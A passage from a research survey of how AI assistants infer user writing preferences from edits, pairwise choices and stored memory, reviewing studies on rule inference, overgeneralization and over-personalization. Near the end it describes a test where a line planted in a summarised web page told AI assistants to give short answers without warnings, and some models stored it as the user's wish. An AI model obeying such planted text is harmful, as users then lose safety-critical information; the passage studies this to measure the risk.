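| After Priya and Tom argued about venues, the team chose Leeds. | The team chose Leeds. | The team chose Leeds. |
| Tom worried about the cost, but the team approved the budget. | The team approved the budget. | The team approved the budget. |
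| Priya will book the hotel by Friday. | No change | Deleted |

The second rule could produce good summaries for weeks, then fail when a meeting ends with a task for one person. Checking it against more of her edits would reveal the problem only if one of them involved such a task.

The same problem arises when models infer preferences from pairwise choices, because the options usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports experiments with about 900 people in which predictions improved when participants could see and correct what the model had inferred. The manager could likewise reject the second rule immediately, as long as she thought of the hotel booking.

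### Small models that write rules for larger ones

Unlike CIPHER and PROSE, which don't change the model's parameters, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, trained a small model to write the rules. A large model attempted each text without knowing anything about the author, then compared its attempt with the author's actual text and wrote rules describing the differences. The researchers trained the small model, Llama-3-8B, to produce those rules from the writing request alone. For a new request, the small model writes the rules and the large one follows them.

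The comparisons used emails from the energy company Enron, *New Yorker* articles and Amazon reviews. Judges saw the author's real text and chose the output that resembled it most. The table gives the share of comparisons that the rule-writing method won.

| Compared with | GPT-4o as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no training | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| Small model, fine-tuned on the author's texts | 83.9% | 92.2% |
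| Large model, no examples | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Large model with a few examples | 62.0% | 73.4% |

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning unfairly favours the rules, because the fine-tuned small model had to write the text itself, while the rule-writing model could leave that to a much larger one. The untrained small model lost about as often as the fine-tuned one, which suggests that the size of the model writing the text matters a great deal. The fine-tuned model also often invented important facts, which the human judges disliked. The comparison with a large model that sees a few examples is fairer, and the rules' advantage there is smaller.

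Shashidhar and colleagues have evidence that the rules capture something personal. They trained separate rule-writing models on five Enron employees and tested each one on all five people's emails. Each model did best on the person it had learned from. However, an email can resemble someone's old one without being what that person wanted, and the researchers couldn't ask the employees.

The same study found that rules written by expert annotators worked 16.8% worse than those written by models. The researchers suspect that models interpret words like "concise" differently from people. If so, a user may misunderstand what a rule means to the model even when the rule steers it well, which makes the rule harder for her to check.

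*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also trains a small model to write instructions for a larger one, but never shows it a correct rule. The small model writes advice for each task, the larger model acts on it, and the score for the result is the reward in reinforcement learning. One test was to write reviews for named users, each with a hidden preference. Across the personalisation tests, GPT-5 earned 85–100% of the possible reward with this advice, and 40–60% with methods that give it one fixed prompt. A user can read each piece of advice but, as with training on corrections, has no lasting rule to edit.

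### Edits by real people

Most of these results depend on simulated users, who may be unusually easy to learn from. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. Both GPT-4o and the people edited summaries for an assigned audience, such as children watching television. One method put past edits in the prompt, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences.

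After one edit from the simulated user, both methods beat a system that learned nothing. With people, showing past edits brought no significant improvement. The running list did, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou don't trust that result and conclude that neither method helped. The sample was small, they had excluded more than half of the people who finished, and their methods lacked CIPHER's search for similar documents. The study is therefore weak evidence against CIPHER itself, but it is a good reason to doubt that gains with simulated users carry over to people.

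A model can read too much into an edit. One participant, writing for children, cut a summary of Google's NotebookLM to two plain sentences. The model inferred 11 preferences, including a factual tone, consistent present tense and no imagery. But the original had no imagery to remove, and the instructions had asked for something exciting and fun. The participant may only have wanted to finish quickly. In other cases, the model wrote that the user had "shortened the summary significantly" but didn't record the length, and later summaries were no shorter.

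People may also leave in things they wouldn't have written, so an unedited sentence is weak evidence that the user likes it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they reflected their own style. By an automatic measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided, but participants felt that the edited and unaided texts represented them equally well. They may have missed the remaining traces of the model or not cared about them, and a system that learns from the edits would treat the two cases alike. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people edited a model's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and their edits were much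 rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected.

Some newer systems try to interpret edits more cautiously. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that first uses a model to check whether an edit to an email concerns style. The system learns nothing from edits that only change content, such as a date. For style edits, the model records the situation as well as the change, for instance that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first contacting a colleague about available dates. This preserves the context needed to decide when a later rule should apply.

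*Promptile* (2026) applies the same idea to the stored preferences themselves. When a user repeatedly rewrites a preference, the system keeps her version and suggests it in similar situations. If she often rejects a preference in one situation, the system becomes less likely to suggest it there but keeps it available elsewhere. Because her edits correct the wording she wants the model to follow, the system has to guess less than when it sees only a changed draft.

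## How much of a set of choices can a short list of principles explain?

A choice between two answers gives a writer model less information than an edit does. An edit shows which words the user wanted to change, whereas two answers usually differ in many ways at once. But choices are quick to make, and developers collect them in large numbers to train and rank models, so several groups have tried to find rules that would explain them.

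Findeis and colleagues call this problem Inverse Constitutional AI, because Constitutional AI goes from principles to choices and they wanted to go from choices to principles. They look for the constitution *c* that maximises

agreement(*p*, *M*(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*,

where *p* stands for the person's choices and *M*(*c*) for the choices a model *M* makes with the constitution in its prompt. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match, and *n* is the largest number of principles allowed. Without that limit, a list could contain a separate rule for every choice and explain nothing.

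Their algorithm has five steps.

1. Generate. A model sees one pair at a time, with the person's choice, and proposes rules that might explain it, each of ten words or fewer and starting "Select the response that...". Two different prompts, one of which asks for bad traits, make the proposals more varied.
2. Cluster. A program groups the proposals by meaning. It does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings.
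3. Sample. The program picks one proposal at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. Test. A model applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for one of the answers, or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. Filter. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*, usually five.

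When Findeis and colleagues skipped the last two steps and picked principles at random from the groups, agreement fell in every test, in one case from 87% to 52%. Evidently, many of the explanations a model gives for a single choice don't hold for the person's other choices.

### Coverage and accuracy

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, define three measures that are easy to confuse.

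- Coverage is the share of comparisons to which a principle applies.
- Per-principle accuracy is the share of those covered comparisons in which the principle favours the answer the person chose.
- Reconstruction accuracy is the share of all comparisons in which the whole list leads to the person's choice. Researchers preferably measure it on choices they held back when writing the list.

Suppose the manager from the earlier example compares two summaries of each of ten meetings, and a writer model proposes two principles.

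| Meetings | "Select the summary that leaves out the discussion" | "Select the summary that flags missed deadlines" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Right | Not relevant |
| 7 | Right | Right |
| 8 | Wrong | Right |
| 9–10 | Wrong | Not relevant |

The discussion principle has 100% coverage and 70% accuracy, so it alone reproduces seven of the ten choices. The deadline principle has 100% accuracy but only 20% coverage, which is two meetings. Adding it, and giving it priority in any conflict, raises the total only to eight, because the discussion principle already reproduces the choice for one of those two, meeting 7. Used alone, with a coin toss for the other eight meetings, the deadline principle would reproduce about six choices.

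Real principles show the same trade-off. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring overly long answers applied to 97% of comparisons and was right in 58% of those. A principle favouring numbered lists was right 72% of the time but applied to only 18% of comparisons. The length principle would recover seven or eight more choices in every hundred than tossing a coin, and the list principle about four more.

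Coverage also depends on the data. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a difference in bold and italic text was relevant to 60% of comparisons from general chatbot use but only 2% of those in PRISM. A formatting rule could therefore look important in the first dataset and useless in the second.

The total of eight in the manager's case assumes that the deadline principle wins the conflict over meeting 8, but neither principle specifies which should win. If each principle had one vote, the result would be a tie, and the expected total would be 7.5. Clifford and colleagues found that this missing rule matters in practice. When they applied the same lists by giving them to a judge model and by counting the principles' votes, the two methods agreed on only 73% of held-out choices. Different models can also apply the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues then filtered out weak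 principles early and rewrote borderline ones using examples of their successes and failures. This improved coverage and accuracy, but the judge model's reconstruction accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, well within the margin of error.

### How well the lists reproduce choices

The table shows how often a model agreed with the original choices, first with a constitution in its prompt and then when Findeis and colleagues asked it only to pick the better answer. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for the synthetic data and GPT-4o for the rest.

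| Choices to reproduce | With constitution | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| Synthetic, tastes the model shares | 92.2% | 100% |
| Synthetic, the opposite tastes | 84.4% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval, original choices | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed choices | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 94.4% | 88.9% |
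| PRISM, group A | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| PRISM, group B | 61.5% | 57.1% |

Each synthetic set contained 30 choices that followed three known rules. The rules based on arbitrary tastes favored cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. For these rules, one principle reproduced 52% of the choices, three reproduced 75%, five 87% and ten 90%. The algorithm needed more than three principles because it didn't reliably pick one for each rule.

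AlpacaEval contains human judgements of answers to ordinary instructions. Findeis and colleagues wrote each constitution from 65 choices and tested it on 65 others. With the original choices, the constitution made GPT-4o slightly worse at predicting people's choices. They suggest that the model concentrated on the few listed principles and made less use of its more detailed knowledge of what people like. A short list is therefore most useful when the user's tastes differ from the model's default choices.

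Inverting GPT-4o's own verdicts would have scored 72.3% on the reversed choices, more than the constitution did, so the constitution's result is less of a success than it looks. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles may push a model into an "opposite persona", making it reverse its judgement even on pairs the principles don't cover. If so, the constitution's score is weak evidence that the individual principles are right.

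Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned a small reward model, a model that predicts which answer people will prefer, on the same choices. It scored 100% on all the synthetic sets, where it was tested on the choices it had trained on, but only 38.5% on the reversed AlpacaEval choices. With 324 training choices it reached 50%, compared with 61.5% for the constitution. The lists of principles need less data, although Findeis and colleagues think a reward model trained on plenty of data might do better.

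The results for individual users are much weaker than they look. User A made 12 choices and user B made 9, and the algorithm was tested on the same choices it learned from. Without a constitution, GPT-4o got 10 of user A's choices right and 8 of user B's. The personal constitutions added about one choice for user A and half a choice for user B, averaged over six runs. Findeis and colleagues also picked these two users because their preferences differed.

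The comparison between groups used 30 choices in which people born in one region (group A) preferred the model Mistral-7b, and 80 in which people born in another region (group B) rejected Llama-2-7b. Group A's constitutions favoured concise answers, while group B's often favoured more detail. Each group's constitution did worse on the other group's choices than no constitution, so the constitutions captured a difference between the two sets. But because people preferred Mistral-7b in every group A choice, any principle that picked out that model's style would have scored well, whether or not the style was what people liked.

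Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied individuals on a much larger scale, using ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants. A statistical model fitted to everyone's ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs. Adding information about the individual, such as their stated priorities or other ratings, improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

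Chen and colleagues still found lasting differences in what people want, especially in how much they rewarded length, but a typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated a person's preferences separately from two halves of her conversations, the estimates barely correlated (0.02 on average). They represented preferences as numerical weights rather than written principles, but a constitution based on nine choices has the same shortage of evidence.

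### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the reason

Half of the constitutions for the original AlpacaEval choices included a principle in favour of verbose or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed it. Longer answers often contain more information, so a rule favouring length will fit many of the choices made by someone who wants information.

Chen and colleagues found much the same in PRISM. Before the conversations, participants rated how much they valued factual, helpful or creative answers, among other things. Nobody asked them about length, but of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest link with how they rated the answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative.

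Participants' reasons for a choice closely followed how they perceived the answer but had almost no connection to its measured length. A person who says she chose an answer because it was informative may be describing her impression accurately, without knowing that length contributed to it. The distinction matters for a stored rule because a target model told to be informative might add useful facts, while one told to write longer answers could just add padding.

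Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later rewarded length less, but the relative importance they gave to the survey's broad qualities didn't predict this. So if the manager types "too long", she gives a writer model information that it probably couldn't get from her ranking of accuracy, creativity and safety.

People can also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. The participants in Wu's experiment defended answers they had rejected. Wu also describes a study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they talked instead about differences in quality that didn't exist.

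A writer model asked to explain those choices from descriptions of the stockings would also have to invent a difference between them. The testing step might discard its explanation, but no principle about the stockings themselves could identify the real cause.

Models can be just as unreliable about their own choices. Wu had 15 models pick the better of two answers, then calmly told them that they had picked the other one and asked why it was stronger. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this in 1.5% of cases when its original reasoning was still in the conversation, but in 51.7% when only its choice remained. Six of the models nearly always noticed the error either way. Still, a model's fluent explanation doesn't prove that the reasons it gives guided its choice.

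Several lists could fit the same choices even if every reason were sincere, just as two rules fitted the manager's edits. Clifford and colleagues found that lists with substantially different content can reconstruct choices equally well. For example, if the summary without the discussion was also the shorter one in all ten of her comparisons, "Select the shorter summary" would have the same coverage and accuracy as the discussion principle.

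A principle that fits a set of choices can be worth finding even if nobody consciously followed it. A model trained on those choices may learn the principle, and developers can look for it before training.

### Finding the differences first

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for how pairs of answers tend to differ, then check which differences predict the choices. They avoid asking a model to guess why someone made each choice.

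Movva and colleagues turn both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other, which gives a long list of numbers describing how the answers differ. Because people can't interpret the individual numbers, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input into a few active features and learns to rebuild the input from them. Theirs has 32 features, of which only about four can be active for a typical pair. With so few available, each feature tends to represent a recurring difference, such as one answer using emojis. The autoencoder is not given information about which answer the person chose.

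A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what they have in common. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its activity. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survived. For each of these, they estimate

Pr(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ),

where *z* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. This deals with the most familiar misleading correlation, though not with others.

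Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, which embeddings handle poorly, so these figures apply to matters of taste and judgement.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that annotators had written for their choices in one dataset, Community Alignment. A judge model matched 60.4% of the written reasons to at least one of the active features. It matched 33.3% to a set of four inactive features picked at random, so it was fairly lenient, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the features often reflect what people noticed.

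The same dataset shows how a real pattern can produce a bad rule. Answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. The annotators probably didn't dislike environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. If a writer model turned this pattern into the rule "avoid mentioning sustainability", a user who asked about solar panels would get a worse answer.

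In a comparison on five datasets, 43 of this method's top 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, against 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the newer method, and counting significant features favours specific, non-overlapping ones. But the newer method also found that Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred answers that complied with toxic requests over refusals, a pattern that Inverse Constitutional AI missed. The older method tended to find broader principles, such as answering the question directly.

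Movva and colleagues also adjusted predictions to individuals by changing only one feature, whether an answer used paragraphs or lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. With 16 conversations per person, the adjustment improved a standard measure of prediction by 1.1 points. This gain is small, but it suggests that a few choices are more useful when a system uses them to settle one question on which people differ.

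### Letting people correct the inferences

A system can also show people what it has inferred and let them correct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with moral dilemmas and movies. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many sample pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas or emotional depth for the movies. The method links each dimension to a direction in the embeddings, so it can use the movies a person picks to estimate how much she cares about emotional depth.

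They ran two experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, one on dilemmas with 450 participants and one on movies with 449. Each participant made 20 choices. One group only made choices, while the others also saw three inferences after each choice. One of these groups could affirm or remove the inferences, and another could adjust them on a five-point scale, from wanting to skip something to loving it. The table shows the change in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points.

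| Change to the method | Dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions, plus affirming or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Named dimensions, plus adjusting inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The two lower rows show what the corrections added to the named dimensions. Three of the four changes were statistically significant improvements; the fourth, a small loss for movies, was not significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the weight given to the corrections after the sessions, using other participants' data. The settings used during the sessions understated the gains. Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, which is also when a personal constitution is least reliable.

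Neither experiment involved choosing between chatbot answers. The researchers also applied the method to such answers, without testing it on people. There, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with about 15% for the dilemmas and movies. Differences between chatbot answers may be harder to sum up in a few named qualities.

In every version of the experiment, people preferred the summaries that included their corrections. The preference was strong even among those who affirmed or removed inferences about movies, although their corrections hadn't made the predictions more accurate. They may have preferred these summaries simply because they recognised their own input.

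## When does a rule apply where the user did not want it?

A rule can match exactly what a user meant and still spoil an answer she wasn't thinking of when she gave the feedback. This is overgeneralization, the opposite of the error in ConstitutionMaker, where the budget rule covered too little.

To measure whether a rule applies where the user did not want it, researchers need prompts where the rule should apply and prompts where it should not. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) used three kinds of prompts. In one of its examples, a user wants answers to specific Python coding questions to contain only a code snippet, with no explanation.

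| Kind of prompt | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Give only the code |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as before |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as before |

Near-scope prompts resemble the feedback in wording or topic, but the feedback shouldn't change how the model answers them. A model that reacts only to the word "Python" would handle the question about Haiti normally but get the one about Julia wrong. For the manager's rule about leaving out the discussion, a request for a bedtime story is out of scope, while a request for full minutes for a colleague who missed the meeting would be near-scope.

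### Training a model on one sentence of feedback

Stephan and colleagues wanted a model to follow a sentence of feedback without needing it in every prompt. Their method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), first builds a training set.

1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and lists categories of request that are slightly broader than it, such as data structures in various languages.
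2. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection of general instructions.
3. The target model answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback.
4. The target model revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. For the Queue class, it would keep the code and cut the explanation.

Training then minimises

*L* = *L*_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ *L*_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ *L*_SFT(near-scope).

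The first term teaches the new behaviour. It uses direct preference optimization, a common way to train on pairwise preferences. If *x* is a prompt, *y*⁻ the original answer and *y*⁺ the revised one, then

*L*_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]),

averaged over the in-scope pairs. Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer during training, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the revised answer gains more probability than the original answer does.

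The other two terms discourage changes to the rest of the model's behaviour. Each is the average of −log π(*y*|*x*), where *y* is the answer the model gave before training, so the loss rises if that answer becomes less likely. The terms are weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. Stephan and colleagues found that both weights had to be above zero. They set λ₁ to 0.2 and found that raising λ₂ above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence to the feedback while barely reducing overgeneralization.

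The first term strongly favors revised answers over the originals. Stephan and colleagues show that if β were 1, the ideal result of training on this term would be a model that writes like the revisions. Smaller values exaggerate the difference between revised and original answers, and the researchers used 0.1. At that value, an answer twice as likely among the revisions as among the originals would in theory gain a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, over an answer equally likely in both. The term does not cover prompts outside the scope.

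### What C3PO changed

The researchers wrote 50 pieces of feedback and had GPT-4 write another 50. They applied each one separately to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model. For every test prompt, they compared the new answer with the original model's answer and scored the difference from −1 to 1, where 1 means the new answer follows the feedback much better.

S_in is the average score on in-scope prompts, so higher is better. S_out is the average size of the change, in either direction, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so lower is better. The overall score is (S_in + 1 − S_out)/2.

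| Method | S_in | S_out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| First term of the C3PO loss only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

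For plain prompting, the overall score is (0.677 + 1 − 0.503)/2 = 0.587. For C3PO, it is (0.563 + 1 − 0.150)/2 = 0.7065. A model that ignored the feedback and kept giving its old answers would score 0.5, as would one that followed the feedback perfectly on every prompt, relevant or not. Plain prompting therefore scored only slightly better than ignoring the feedback, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where relevant.

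When the model was asked to explain first whether the feedback applied, unwanted changes fell by half, but adherence also fell by about two fifths, and the overall score barely changed. The model seems to have become less likely to use the feedback overall, without getting much better at identifying where it applied.

C3PO also reduced adherence somewhat, but it removed 70% of the unwanted change. It trains a small separate set of parameters for each piece of feedback. Stephan and colleagues added two such sets together for each of ten pairs of feedback, and the model followed both pieces about as well as it had followed each alone. A developer could in principle also withdraw a piece of feedback by leaving its set out, which is harder after ordinary training. But each one-sentence piece of feedback needs its own training run, with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts.

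### Who decided the scope

No user took part in this experiment. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts, so its prompts determined where each rule was supposed to apply. GPT-4 also scored 86 of the 100 human-written items. Simple programs scored the other 14, such as a request for the word "lol" in texts to friends.

A user could disagree with GPT-4's boundary. For example, another of its near-scope prompts for the Python feedback is a question about which C++ libraries are good for trees. A user who wants bare code because she is an experienced programmer might like a short snippet there too, and the test would then count behaviour she likes as overgeneralization.

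The feedback was also easier to interpret than most real complaints, because every item named the situation it applied to. GPT-4 was instructed to invent an effect and a domain and join them with a word like "when" or "for", as in "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared". The manager who typed "This is too long" named no domain. The experiment therefore tests whether a model respects a stated scope, and provides little evidence about whether it can infer one. The poor result for plain prompting is more striking because the feedback stated the scope.

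C3PO also had an advantage over prompting. GPT-4 wrote both its training and test prompts, using the same categories, so C3PO had already been trained on the kind of borderline cases that GPT-4 writes.

More recent evidence suggests that models are poor judges of when users want remembered information used. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to memories about the person for only one of them. When people had a clear preference, they chose the answer written with memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging the pairs with access to the memories, chose it 67% of the time. It agreed with people on 58% of pairs, compared with 55% for always picking the answer written without memories. A written list of criteria, including when not to use a memory, raised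 agreement only to about 60%.

People aren't fully consistent either. Ten who came back three days later repeated 74% of their strong preferences. The memories included facts about people's lives as well as their preferences, and the researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a large difference. These results don't show that GPT-4 misjudged the Python prompts, but a judge model that rates personalization higher than users do would underestimate how often a rule applies where users don't want it.

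### Have newer models improved?

Mistral-7B is far behind current models, so its results may no longer be typical. Recent studies look at the same problem in assistants with memory, and many call it over-personalization. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) divides it into three forms: bringing up personal details the question doesn't call for, repeating the same details across questions, and agreeing with the user even when the facts don't support it.

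For the first form, they wrote "fully irrelevant" questions, which have nothing to do with the user's stored interests, and "baiting" questions, which only seem related to them. These correspond closely to out-of-scope and near-scope prompts. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini had nothing personal to bring up, so it scored nearly 100 out of 100 on both kinds. With simple retrieval of past conversations, it scored 78 on irrelevant questions and 59 on baiting ones. With Mem0, it scored 48 and 46.

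Retrieval is partly at fault. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems returned many entries even when none was relevant to the question, leaving the model to ignore them. OP-Bench covers models from 2024 and 2025. Its memories are mostly personal facts and interests, so it is only indirect evidence about rules.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison of old and new models. The researchers gave each model a profile with five style preferences, such as a humorous tone or bold text, and asked it to write to recipients like a tax official or a landlord's screening company. Three of the researchers decided which preferences suited each letter, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. The table shows how often models applied unsuitable preferences and how often they applied suitable ones. The last two columns show the same rates when the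 prompt told the model to leave out unsuitable preferences.

| Model | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 38% | 50% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 69% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

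Mistral 7B v0.3, the successor to the model that Stephan and colleagues used, applied unsuitable preferences least often of the models in the study, but only because it often failed to apply preferences at all. GPT-5.2 applied about as many unsuitable preferences and followed far more of the suitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro applied nearly every preference. In one failure that Yoon and colleagues show, a loan application addressed the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". Every model could list all the preferences when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the differences.

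Without an instruction to be selective, newer models follow stored preferences more often but don't reliably misapply them less often. Adding the instruction reduces errors substantially. Three of the four models that received it cut their error rates to between 13% and 22% and lost at most four points of adherence. Mistral-7B lost much more adherence when it became more cautious in Stephan and colleagues' experiment. Without the instruction, reasoning made models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. With it, the reasoning version of Qwen3 made fewer errors and followed more suitable preferences than the version without reasoning.

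These cases were easy, however, because hardly anyone would want emojis in a letter to a tax official, and Yoon and colleagues had removed the examples on which their annotators disagreed. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested subtler cases on eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It used 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user makes the same request and has the same preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. The situations might differ in who a meal is for, or in how much time or money is available. Because the request is worded the same way in both, the model has to use what it learned about the situation earlier in the conversation.

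Most models did fairly well when they could choose from four prepared replies. Claude Opus 5 chose a suitable reply in both situations for 66% of pairs, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 58%. When they had to write their own answers, all eight models usually followed the preference in both situations, from 71% of pairs for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for Grok 4.6, and they handled both situations properly in only 4% to 18% of pairs. Using a stricter prompt, with a warning that a preference can be true without being applicable, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 18% to 27%.

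In one case, a user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, but her wristband at a market has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when given a list of replies, but told her to skip it and get coffee later at another shop when it wrote its own answer. Lu and colleagues count this answer as a failure because it ignores the limits of the situation. But someone who drinks only one kind of coffee might well prefer to wait.

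The low success rates in such cases are hard to interpret, because one model wrote the situations and another scored the answers. The researchers also left out answers that offered one option in case the preference applied and another in case it didn't, which some users would find acceptable. Even so, it is informative that the models often recognised the suitable reply when choosing but didn't write one like it.

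Some of the disagreement comes from treating scope as a yes-or-no matter. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses three levels. A liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may support a suggestion when the user orders dinner, while vegetarianism should dominate the order. A rule can include such limits. Zhou and colleagues, for example, wrote preferences with conditions and exceptions for their simulated users. But most stored preferences are a single short line, so the target model has to guess how much weight the user would give them.

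Models now apply stored preferences where the user did not want them less often, provided the right behaviour is obvious and the prompt asks them to be selective. When the distinction is finer, models released in 2026 still tend to follow a stored preference whenever its topic comes up.

### When "keep it short" reaches the wrong question

The manager's complaint about length is an example of a preference that is harmful only in some situations. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this on 100 questions about everyday decisions in areas such as health, money and safety. Each answer needed to include two or three critical items. For example, when a user with an attached garage asks where to run a generator out of the rain, the answer has to warn them about carbon monoxide. The table shows how often answers left out at least one critical item, with and without a stored note that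 the user "prefers short, simple answers".

| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the answers with gaps gave no sign that anything was missing, so a user could not tell from the answer itself. A short answer could still include critical information. Gemini's 23-word answer to the generator question included a warning about distance from the house. Models wrote and checked the list of critical items, with Cahyono as the only human reviewer, so the exact percentages depend on which items they counted as critical. The increase for every model is harder to dismiss, because the two conditions differed only in one line of memory.

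A model can also overgeneralize when it writes the note. In one test, a user asked for a two-line summary of a news article, and GLM-5.3 Flash then stored a preference for brevity in 45% of cases. In another, users mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78–100% of cases, often as a general trait. GPT-6 Luna wrote that later sessions should use gentle language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. Four of the five models then left out critical items more often on other subjects, although for most of them Cahyono couldn't clearly separate the effect of the remark from the effect of having had any earlier chat.

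Sometimes the preference doesn't come from the user. Cahyono took a web page that the user wanted summarised and added a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the line every time as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings, and 93% of Gemini's later answers and 84% of DeepSeek's lacked a critical item. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't save the wish for no warnings, and their answers didn't get worse.

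Cahyono tried two remedies with users whose notes said they were anxious and liked brevity, and who also asked the assistant to keep it simple. One was a one-line instruction never to leave out anything important and to mention any omitted details, which mostly produced disclaimers. Silent omissions fell to 2–8% of answers, but Gemini still left out a critical item in 58% of answers, down from 68%.

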